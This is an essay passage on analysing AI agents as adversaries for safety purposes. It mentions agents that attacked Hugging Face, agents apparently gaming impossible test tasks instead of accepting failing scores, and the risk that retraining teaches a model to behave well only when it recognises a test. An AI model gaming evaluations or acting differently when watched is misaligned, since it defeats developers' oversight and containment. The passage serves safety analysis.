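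An analyst can treat an agent as an adversary without settling whether it really wants things. The agent only has to respond to the safeguard, as Eve did when she forged the checksum. By that standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were adversaries, but the model that sent the false tip was not. An investigator who assumed the tip was part of a plan would probably have wasted a lot of time.

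Young and Leveson's argument from control, their reason for leaving attackers until late in the analysis, is also weaker for AI agents, because a developer has much more control over its own agent than over a human attacker and can often read its reasoning. OpenAI can try to train a model to accept a failing score, and it can remove impossible tasks from its tests. Both remedies depend on knowing why the agents did what they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents. Retraining may fail, though, or teach the model to behave well only when it recognises a test, so the developer still needs containment that works whatever the model's intent.
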